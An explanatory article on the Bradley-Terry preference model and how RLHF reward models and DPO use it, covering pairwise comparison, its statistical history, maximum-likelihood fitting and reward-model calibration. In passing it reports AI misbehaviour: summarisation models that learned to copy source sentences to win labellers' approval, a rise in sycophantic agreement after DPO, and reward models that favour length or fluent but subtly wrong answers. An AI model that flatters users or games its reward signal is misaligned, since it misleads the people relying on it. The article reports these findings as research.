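# The Bradley-Terry Preference Model in RLHF and DPO

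## How language models are trained on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Training uses a numerical signal derived from tens of thousands of these choices to make the model more likely to give the kind of answer people pick. Deriving that signal usually involves the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating hidden scores from paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, applies the same formula directly to the language model, without a separate scoring network.

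### The probability of a whole response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these along a response gives the probability of the response as a whole. With x for the prompt, π for the model and t₁, t₂, t₃ for the tokens of a response y:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

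In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats a language model as a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the complete response as the action.

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the product becomes very small. For 200 tokens at 0.7 each, it is about 10⁻³¹. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead (natural logarithms, here and below). The three-token response has a log probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41, and the 200-token response has one of about −71.

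Every token adds a zero or negative term to a response's log-probability, so a longer response nearly always has a lower log-probability, whatever its quality. A 400-token response with the same probability of 0.7 per token would have a log-probability of −143. The raw log-probability is therefore a poor guide to quality. The change in log-probability for one fixed response is much more informative, and DPO works entirely with such changes. If training moves the 200-token response from −71 to −69, that response becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

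### What imitation leaves out

Pretraining on internet text produces a model that continues text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question isn't always an answer. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the log-probability of those responses token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts for this step. The resulting SFT model answers in the manner of its examples.

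Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, however, that training a model to imitate demonstrations with a likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a poorly chosen synonym. It also raises the probability of every demonstration, including careless ones, because nothing in the data marks any response as worse than another.

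A comparison marks one response as worse, and this seems to matter a good deal. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the open model family of that name, describes a set of pairs in which a stronger model wrote the chosen (preferred) response and a weaker model wrote the rejected one. It reports that further SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the model's results on every evaluation task, while preference training on the full pairs raised them well above the SFT model's. Both runs used the same good responses, but the second also included the poorer ones and a loss that could use the contrast.

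### Why people compare

Writing a good response is slow, and people can sometimes recognise success without being able to produce it themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons of video clips, each one or two seconds long, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody had to demonstrate the joint movements or write a formula for a backflip. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* described the task as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Comparisons have a similar but smaller advantage for text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

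Scoring responses out of ten would also spare raters from writing, but scores are hard to keep consistent. Two raters may give the same response a seven and a five, and one rater's standards may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent absolute scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty with text in their early experiments.

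The most direct measurements come from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014). The researchers ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave a number for every item, and others said which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings so that they could count both groups' errors the same way. On distances between cities, people who compared got 17% of orderings wrong and took 84 seconds, while people who gave numbers got 46% wrong and took 305 seconds. Comparing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks. The difference in errors was smallest in the task most like judging a chatbot's answers, rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. Taglines have no correct rating, so "error" there meant disagreement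 between participants, and the rates were 29% for comparing and 31% for giving numbers. Comparing still took less time (251 seconds against 342).

A comparison of two items carries at most one bit of information, while a rating on a hundred-point scale could in principle carry more than six. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings.

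### From a choice to a number

People often disagree even when they only have to compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of the data should therefore predict the probability that a person will prefer one response, rather than treat each choice as a fact about which response is better.

Probabilities are awkward to build from scores because they must stay between 0 and 1. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so any difference between two scores can be read as log-odds. If 80 people in 100 prefer response A to response B, the odds on A are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. An even split has log-odds of 0, and if 80 in 100 preferred B, the log-odds on A would be −1.39.

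The sigmoid function, 1/(1+exp(−z)), converts log-odds z back to a probability. For z = 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the probability is 1/1.135, or about 0.88. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden score, called its reward, and that the log-odds of preferring one response to another are the first response's reward minus the second's.

### The pipeline

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the field, still give the standard RLHF pipeline as three stages. The first is SFT. In the second, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model on the results: a separate network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In the third stage the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often one called PPO, adjusts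 the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. (The common name "two-stage RLHF" counts only the reward model and the reinforcement learning, with SFT as preparation.)

Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts in the second stage of training the InstructGPT models. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The third stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model replaced the labellers. Developers can repeat the last two stages, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons were of responses from SFT models.

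The reward model used in the third stage is only an approximation, fitted to responses of a certain kind, and a policy that drifts far from those responses may get high scores for poor text. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. This distance is the KL divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference.

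Suppose only two responses to a prompt are possible and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or 0.193. The divergence would be 0 if the policies were identical. A policy that produced the first response every time would have a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69. The coefficient beta is the amount subtracted from the reward for each unit of divergence.

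DPO replaces the second and third stages with a single stage, in which developers train the policy directly on the comparisons. They use a sigmoid loss like the reward model's, but replace the reward with beta times a log-ratio. To compute the log-ratio, they divide the policy's probability for a response by the reference policy's and take the log. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or sampling responses during training.

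### How the method developed

RLHF in its modern form began in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added a first step of imitating demonstrations, similar to the SFT that now precedes preference training. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to language models. With 5,000 comparisons they could change the style of a model's text so that people preferred it to the original model's 86% of the time. Training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, however, produced what they called "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether text was copied. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers much more closely in 2020 and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons of summaries.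 Labellers preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method to a wide range of instructions. Labellers preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in May 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that it took until about that autumn for people to find data and settings that made DPO work, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a lot of research on it.

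### When the labeller is a model

AI systems now do much of the labelling that people used to do. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from the Japanese project LLM-jp, describes SFT followed by DPO with no reinforcement learning. The project sampled four responses per prompt from its own SFT model and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score them, using a scale of 1 to 10 for general prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided that the best scored above 6 and the two were at least 2 points apart. This produced about 155,000 pairs for the smaller of the project's two models. The judge gives absolute scores, which people do badly, yet once the pairs are selected the pipeline keeps only the order of the two responses, so a pair scored 9 and 7 enters the loss on the same terms as a pair scored 10 and 1.

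The method also works on a tiny scale. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), an AI judge compared each pair twice, and only pairs that received the same verdict both times were used for DPO. The first round trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 89 pairs and took under five minutes of compute. In a blind evaluation on held-out prompts, the new version won 18 comparisons, lost 2 and tied 4. The model fairly clearly improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain with so few comparisons.

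Olmo 3's developers labeled many preference pairs by model size instead of using a judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data included 125,000 pairs in which the chosen response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the presumption that the larger model's answer is better. A GPT judge labeled another 125,000 pairs.

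The loss is calculated from a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, regardless of who or what did the choosing. But the source of the pairs can affect how the trained model behaves. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the strong-versus-weak pairs alone. A hidden score fitted to such data reflects the process that produced the labels, which may not match what people want.

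Three questions remain. What does the Bradley-Terry model assume about the choices, whether a person or an AI makes them? How does the sigmoid loss follow from that assumption, first for a reward model and then for DPO? How do beta and the reference policy affect the final policy?

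## The Bradley-Terry model of pairwise choice

The Bradley-Terry model has three equivalent forms. In the oldest, each item has a positive strength, s, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is A's share of the pair's total strength:

P(A over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4, so its odds of winning are 3 to 1, the ratio of the two strengths.

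Logarithms turn ratios into differences. Let r(A) = ln s(A) be A's score, or reward. The same probability is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the softmax of the two scores: a function that exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form used in RLHF and DPO, the sigmoid of the score difference:

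P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Scores of 1 and 0, for instance, correspond to strengths of 2.718 and 1. The ratio form gives 2.718/3.718, or 0.731, and the sigmoid of the score difference, 1, is also 0.731.

### From chess to taste tests

In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* (2013), Zermelo stated the ratio formula without arguing for it and applied it to the 1924 New York tournament. Emanuel Lasker, who won the tournament, wrote to him in appreciation, but the field then saw little work for about 25 years.

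Bradley and Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. They were interested in food tasting. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that tasters find it easier to judge a few samples at a time, and that their senses tire less. In one example from the 1952 paper, two tasters compare pork roasts from pigs on different diets. In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an assumption about choices among any number of options.

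Chess players know the model through Elo ratings, which Glickman traces to Zermelo's formula. In the usual modern version, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected result of 1/(1+10^(−d/400)). This is the sigmoid with d rescaled, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points.

### Odds multiply along a chain

Suppose that responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A and B differ by 1, as do B and C, so A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time. A and C differ by 2, so A must beat C 88.1% of the time. The odds multiply, so if A is 2.718 to 1 against B and B is 2.718 to 1 against C, then A is 2.718 × 2.718 = 7.389 to 1 against C, which is a probability of 7.389/8.389 = 0.881.

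This is the model's main testable prediction. Preferences don't have to satisfy it. People could prefer A to B and B to C at these rates and still prefer A to C only 75% of the time, or even prefer C to A. Ten items form 45 pairs, each with its own preference rate, but the model has only nine independent score differences to fit them all.

The prediction that odds multiply along chains is equivalent to the model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, credit I. J. Good with deriving the model from this rule in 1955. In outline, the argument takes any item as a reference and defines every other item's score as its log-odds against that reference. If odds multiply along chains for every set of three items, log-odds add, so the log-odds of A over B must equal A's score minus B's, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

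Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. Version 2 beat version 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and version 3 beat version 1 in 39 of 54. Multiplying those odds predicts that version 2 should beat version 1 about 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won 112 of 140, or 80%. With samples this small, the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. Bradley's test of all the compared pairs together gives a chi-square statistic of 2.02 with two degrees of freedom. If the model were exactly right, a discrepancy at least that large would occur about 36% of the time. The test is fairly weak, since 372 comparisons could easily miss a moderate departure from the model.

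Nobody in that experiment compared versions 3 and 4, but the fitted strengths predict that tasters would prefer version 3 about 62% of the time. Much of the model's practical value comes from predicting untested comparisons like this one, and these predictions are only as accurate as the chain rule.

Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his data from food technology and consumer testing. When it did not fit, one or more items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. Other human comparisons, including judgments of chatbot responses, can also depart from the model's predictions.

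### Noise in the judgment

The sigmoid can also come from a model of how people judge. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person comparing the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. He supposed that each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model, in which each item has a fixed score plus random noise and the person picks the item with the higher total.

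Thurstone used Gaussian noise. In Case V, his simplest case, the noise has the same spread for every item. The difference between two Gaussian noises is also Gaussian, so the probability of preferring A follows the cumulative normal curve, which is S-shaped much like the sigmoid.

Bradley-Terry follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution instead. This is a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of a value no greater than x is exp(−exp(−x)). Adding B's score r(B) shifts the curve, so the probability that B's impression is no greater than x becomes exp(−s(B) exp(−x)), where s(B) is exp(r(B)) as before. Differentiating the same expression for A gives the density of A's impression at x, which is s(A) exp(−x) exp(−s(A) exp(−x)).

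A person prefers A when A's impression lands at some value x and B's falls below it. If the two noises are independent, the probability is the product of those two expressions, added up over every x:

P(A over B) = ∫ s(A) exp(−x) exp(−(s(A) + s(B)) exp(−x)) dx

Substituting u = exp(−x) leaves the integral of s(A) exp(−(s(A) + s(B)) u) from zero to infinity, which is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Equivalently, the difference between two independent Gumbel noises has a logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is the sigmoid.

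Hamilton and colleagues describe a rationale for Gumbel noise that Thompson and Singh offered in 1967. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends towards a Gaussian, whereas if it is the maximum of them, its distribution tends in many common cases towards a Gumbel. It's hard to see why a reader's opinion of an essay should follow the maximum rather than the average, and Gumbel noise is probably popular more because the resulting formula is convenient. Pairwise data couldn't show whether the noise is Gumbel, because Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other noise distributions also have logistic differences and so lead to exactly the same predictions for pairs.

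The choice between Gumbel and Gaussian noise makes little difference to most predictions. The table below sets both models to 73.1% for items one step apart, then compares their predictions for items further apart.

| Steps apart | Bradley-Terry (sigmoid) | Thurstone Case V (normal curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% |

At two steps the models differ by one percentage point. Even if the one-step rates were known exactly, it would take about 4,000 comparisons of A with C for that difference to reach two standard errors. Bradley says the two models give very similar results in applications, citing a study of typewriter carbon papers, and likens choosing between them to choosing between logits and probits in biological assays. The relative difference is larger for lopsided pairs. At four steps the weaker item wins 1.8%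 of the time under Bradley-Terry and 0.7% under Thurstone's model, so a single surprising label is stronger evidence against the scores under Thurstone's model. Thurstone was not committed to the Gaussian and suggested that other distributions might be tried.

### Choices among several responses

Luce's assumption, which concerned larger sets of options, implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The probability of choosing an item from a set is then its strength divided by the total strength of the set. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the strengths are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, so a person choosing among all three picks A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. The ratio of A's share to B's is still 2.718. When only two options are on offer, independence places no restriction on choices, and the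 product rule for chains characterises the model instead, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to the assumption with an example that *Debreu's choice model* restates. A traveller is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus. Then a red bus is added, identical to the blue one except for its colour. The traveller presumably still takes the car half the time, and the two buses split the other half. Luce's rule instead gives each option a probability of one third, because it must keep the car and the blue bus at even odds. The same problem could arise with language models if a labeller chose the best of several responses and two of them were nearly identical.

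Yellott considered duplicating every option the same number of times, whereas Debreu duplicated only the bus. Someone choosing between one cup each of coffee, tea and milk should presumably pick coffee as often as someone offered several identical cups of each. Yellott proved that among random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy this condition. He also showed that choices among three items, unlike choices between pairs, are enough to single out Gumbel noise as the basis for Luce's rule.

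Luce's rule extends to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best item, then of the best of those left, and so on. This is the Plackett-Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett, who published it in 1975. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability of choosing A from all three times the probability of choosing B over C, or 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. A appears above B in three of the six possible rankings (ABC, ACB and CAB), whose probabilities are 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066. These add up to 0.731, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A over B. The two models give the same probability for every pair of items.

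### The zero and the unit

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same predictions as scores of 102, 101 and 100, so no one could distinguish them using comparison data. Whoever fits the model has to choose the zero point by convention, for example by making the scores add up to zero. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that a response is worthless or mediocre.

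Labellers usually compare language-model responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt are determined only up to an additive constant. If one response scores 3 on a question about cooking and another scores 1 on a question about tax, we can't conclude from the comparisons that the first response is better. The derivation of DPO depends on being able to shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount.

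The unit is also a convention, since doubling both the width of the noise in people's impressions and every score difference would leave all preference rates unchanged. Bradley-Terry sets the scale of the Gumbel noise to 1, which gives each impression a standard deviation of about 1.28. Thurstone used the standard deviation of an item's noise as his unit. A preference rate of 73.1% therefore corresponds to a difference of 1 in Bradley-Terry scores, about 0.87 in Thurstone's and 174 in Elo points.

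A small score difference may mean that two responses are nearly equal in quality, or that they differ considerably but the judges were inconsistent. The comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases, because the model only estimates quality relative to the noise in the judgments.

### Fitting scores to comparisons

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The log-likelihood is the sum, over all comparisons, of the log of the probability that the model gives to the actual winner:

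log-likelihood = Σ ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

If A beats B in 80 of 100 comparisons, a score difference of 1 gives a log-likelihood of −51.3 and a difference of 2 gives −52.7. A difference of ln 4, about 1.39, maximizes the log-likelihood at −50.0 and reproduces the observed win rate of 80%.

With more items, one set of scores has to fit many pairs at once, but the best scores are still easy to find. Raising the winner's lead from 0 to 1 adds 0.38 to the log of the sigmoid, going from 1 to 2 adds 0.19, and going from 2 to 3 adds 0.08. Because these gains keep shrinking, the log-sigmoid is concave, and so is the log-likelihood, which is a sum of such terms. The log-likelihood therefore has no lower peak where a search could get stuck. If comparisons link all the items, directly or through others, and a maximum exists, the maximum is unique up to adding a constant to every score.

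At the maximum of the likelihood, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In Bradley's taste test, version 2 won 205 comparisons, and its expected number under the fitted model is also 205, to within rounding. Once the number of comparisons for each pair is fixed, the fitted scores depend only on the items' total wins. But who beat whom matters a great deal when testing whether the model is right.

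Zermelo found the maximum by repeating a simple calculation. An item's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each term is the number of comparisons with that opponent divided by the pair's combined strength. If each version in the taste test starts at 0.25 and the strengths are rescaled to add up to 1, the first round gives 0.137, 0.409, 0.250 and 0.204. The values settle at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) presents a similar calculation that reaches the same results, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

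### Items that never lose

If A has beaten B in all 10 comparisons, the likelihood has no maximum, because a larger score difference always makes those results more probable. A difference of 2 gives the ten results a probability of 0.28, a difference of 5 gives 0.935, and a difference of 10 gives 0.9995. The estimated difference therefore grows without limit.

Lester Ford proved in 1957 that no finite estimates exist if the items can be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this result using a diagram with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. For finite estimates to exist, it must be possible to travel from any item to any other by following the arrows.

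Bradley illustrates the failure by altering the taste test so that versions 2 and 3 always beat versions 1 and 4. The score difference between the two groups becomes infinite, but the differences within each group remain finite. Version 2 still beats version 3 in 46 of 63 comparisons, and the fit reproduces that rate exactly. If two groups have never been compared, even through intermediaries, the data do not determine the probability that a member of one beats a member of the other, as Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

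One remedy is to assume in advance that extreme scores are unlikely. Glickman notes that a Bayesian prior on the scores solves this problem even for players who have won every game. If A's and B's scores each have a Gaussian prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ten wins out of ten give a most probable difference of about 2.1, or a predicted win rate of 89%. The estimate depends partly on the prior, and a wider prior would give a larger difference.

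This problem arises constantly in preference data for language models. A response often appears in just one comparison, or in one labeller's ranking, so the best response in each set has never lost. If each response's score were a separate parameter, the maximum-likelihood score differences would all be infinite. A reward model instead computes every score from the same parameters, so the scores cannot vary independently. The loss still falls as the differences grow, and in DPO the margins can therefore grow without limit.

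## Fitting a reward model to comparisons

For each position in a text, a language model's network computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The output layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to make a reward model from such a network, which is to replace the output layer with a linear head. The head computes the reward by multiplying each number in the final list by a weight and adding up the results.

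The network processes the two responses in a pair separately. It reads the prompt with the chosen response and outputs one score, then reads the prompt with the rejected response and outputs another. Only the loss brings them together:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss averaged over all pairs is the negative mean Bradley-Terry log-likelihood, so minimising the loss maximises the likelihood. The reward model takes only one response at a time as input, so it can later score single responses, as the reinforcement-learning stage requires.

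### Why a wrongly ordered pair pulls harder

Let d be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is then ln(1 + exp(−d)), and its slope with respect to d is

−exp(−d) / (1 + exp(−d)) = −(1 − sigmoid(d))

Sigmoid(d) is the model's probability for the choice that the labeller actually made, so the size of the slope is its probability for the opposite choice. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

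−(1 − sigmoid(d)) × (gradient of r(chosen) − gradient of r(rejected))

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which widens the gap between the two scores. The first factor sets how hard each pair pulls.

Suppose a toy reward model has two features, accuracy and length, with weights 1 and 2. An accurate, short response with features (2, 0) scores 2, and a less accurate, long one with features (0, 2) scores 4. One labeller picks the long response and another picks the accurate one.

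| Labeller's choice | r(chosen) | r(rejected) | d | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long response | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| Accurate response | 2 | 4 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

The wrongly ordered pair produces a gradient 7.4 times as large. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on that pair alone changes the weights from 1 and 2 to 1.18 and 1.82, which raises d from −2 to about −1.30. A step on the correctly ordered pair alone would raise its d only from 2 to 2.10.

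The gradient of each comparison's loss with respect to the reward gap is always below 1 in magnitude, but it stays close to 1 for a mislabelled pair that the model orders correctly by a wide margin. Correct labels have to offset it. If 80 of 100 labellers prefer A to B, the gradients cancel at the maximum-likelihood gap of ln 4, where the 80 labels for A contribute 0.2 each and the 20 labels for B contribute 0.8 each, a total of 16 in each direction.

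### Logistic regression on differences

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by taking the sigmoid of a weighted sum of features. With a linear head, d is also a weighted sum, in which each feature is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. Fitting the head is therefore logistic regression on these differences. There is no constant term, because it would favour whichever response came first in the subtraction. A feature with the same value for both responses cancels out.

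Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this version of the model to work by Springall in 1973. They contrast it with the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which had more than 1.7 million comparisons of only 130 chatbots, enough to estimate a separate score for each. A reward model has far fewer comparisons per response and relies on features that responses share, which let it apply what it learns from one pair to responses that nobody has compared. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network fitted to fixed features recovers the true reward differences as the number of comparisons grows.

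Full reward-model training also changes the network that computes the features, so the loss is no longer convex in all the parameters, and different runs can reach different solutions. Stiennon and colleagues found that data order and the head's random starting weights affected results, so they trained between 3 and 10 copies and kept the best.

### The first large reward models

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of summaries to see how accuracy changed with scale. Doubling the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model was sensitive to some small details. When they swapped the participants' roles in a summary, it scored the original higher 97% of the time. But it was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved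 a summary by shortening it, the model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues (2022) shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response could contribute to eight separate updates. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses. Held-out accuracy improved greatly, and training took less compute because the network processed each response only once. The averaging also stops long rankings from dominating, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Without it, a ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four. Ouyang and colleagues used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly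 because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

### How accurate can a reward model be?

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons in the training data. The researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on one set of summaries, but about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparison first. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among their training labellers and 77.3% among a separate group. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, whom the researchers had selected for writing quality rather than for agreement.

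It's tempting to treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a reward model could reach, but the real limit can be higher. Suppose each labeller independently prefers A to B with probability p, where p is at least 0.5. Two labellers agree with probability p² + (1−p)², whereas a model that always picks A matches a labeller with probability p. An agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with very different limits:

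- If every pair is equally hard, p is about 0.836, so a perfect model would be 83.6% accurate.
- If labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest, a perfect model would be only 72.6% accurate.

In general, an agreement rate of a puts the limit somewhere between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

Ouyang and colleagues' reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose comparisons were used in training, and 69.6% of those made by labellers held out of training. The first figure almost equals the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, but it could still have been up to 11 points below the highest achievable accuracy.

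Another result from Stiennon and colleagues suggests that the limit is nearer the upper end. Where they had enough labels, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting wouldn't help if labellers disagreed only on pairs where they were equally likely to choose either option. If every pair were equally hard, and researchers chose as labellers did, voting should raise agreement to about 78%. A reward model trained on many people's choices can similarly average out some of the noise. In a sample of about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

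Noisy labels are still useful for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out comparisons labellers were unsure about reduced accuracy. Dropping the labellers with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

### Do score gaps predict win rates?

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the Bradley-Terry model also predicts a preference rate from the size of the gap between the two scores. A reward model is well calibrated if its predictions match the observed rates.

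Bai and colleagues tested this by measuring how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response in held-out pairs, at each size of score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the sigmoid very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that people preferred the higher-scoring response a little more often than the gap implied.

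This result applies to responses like those in the training data. On a separate set of comparisons, some written by hand, the same kind of model was 86% accurate but made a few confident mistakes. In the worst, it scored a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections far above an honest admission of ignorance.

Calibration can also fail for particular sources of text. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue some language models' responses relative to those models' Elo ratings in Chatbot Arena. It corrects this by adding a constant to all of an overvalued model's scores so that the average predicted win rate matches the one implied by Elo. If the scores implied a 75% win rate where Elo implied 60%, and the score gap were the same in every comparison, the constant would be −0.69.

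### When only the ranking matters

A simple way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores affects the result. For example, cubing scores of 2, 1 and 0 gives 8, 1 and 0, which leaves the selected response unchanged, even though the predicted probability that the first is preferred to the second rises from 73.1% to 99.9%.

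Best-of-n needs a reward model that gives a higher estimated reward to whichever response has the higher true reward. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means trying to get accurate probabilities as well, which may be harder than necessary. As an alternative, they split up the pairs, label each chosen response a win and each rejected response a loss, and train an ordinary classifier to predict wins from single responses. The predicted log-odds of winning are then used as the score.

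They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 setups. The six base models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without SFT, and the prompts came from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Labels came from an existing "golden" reward model instead of labellers, with simulated noise that made between 5% and 38% of them wrong. They then used each trained reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and measured how much this improved the score the golden model gave.

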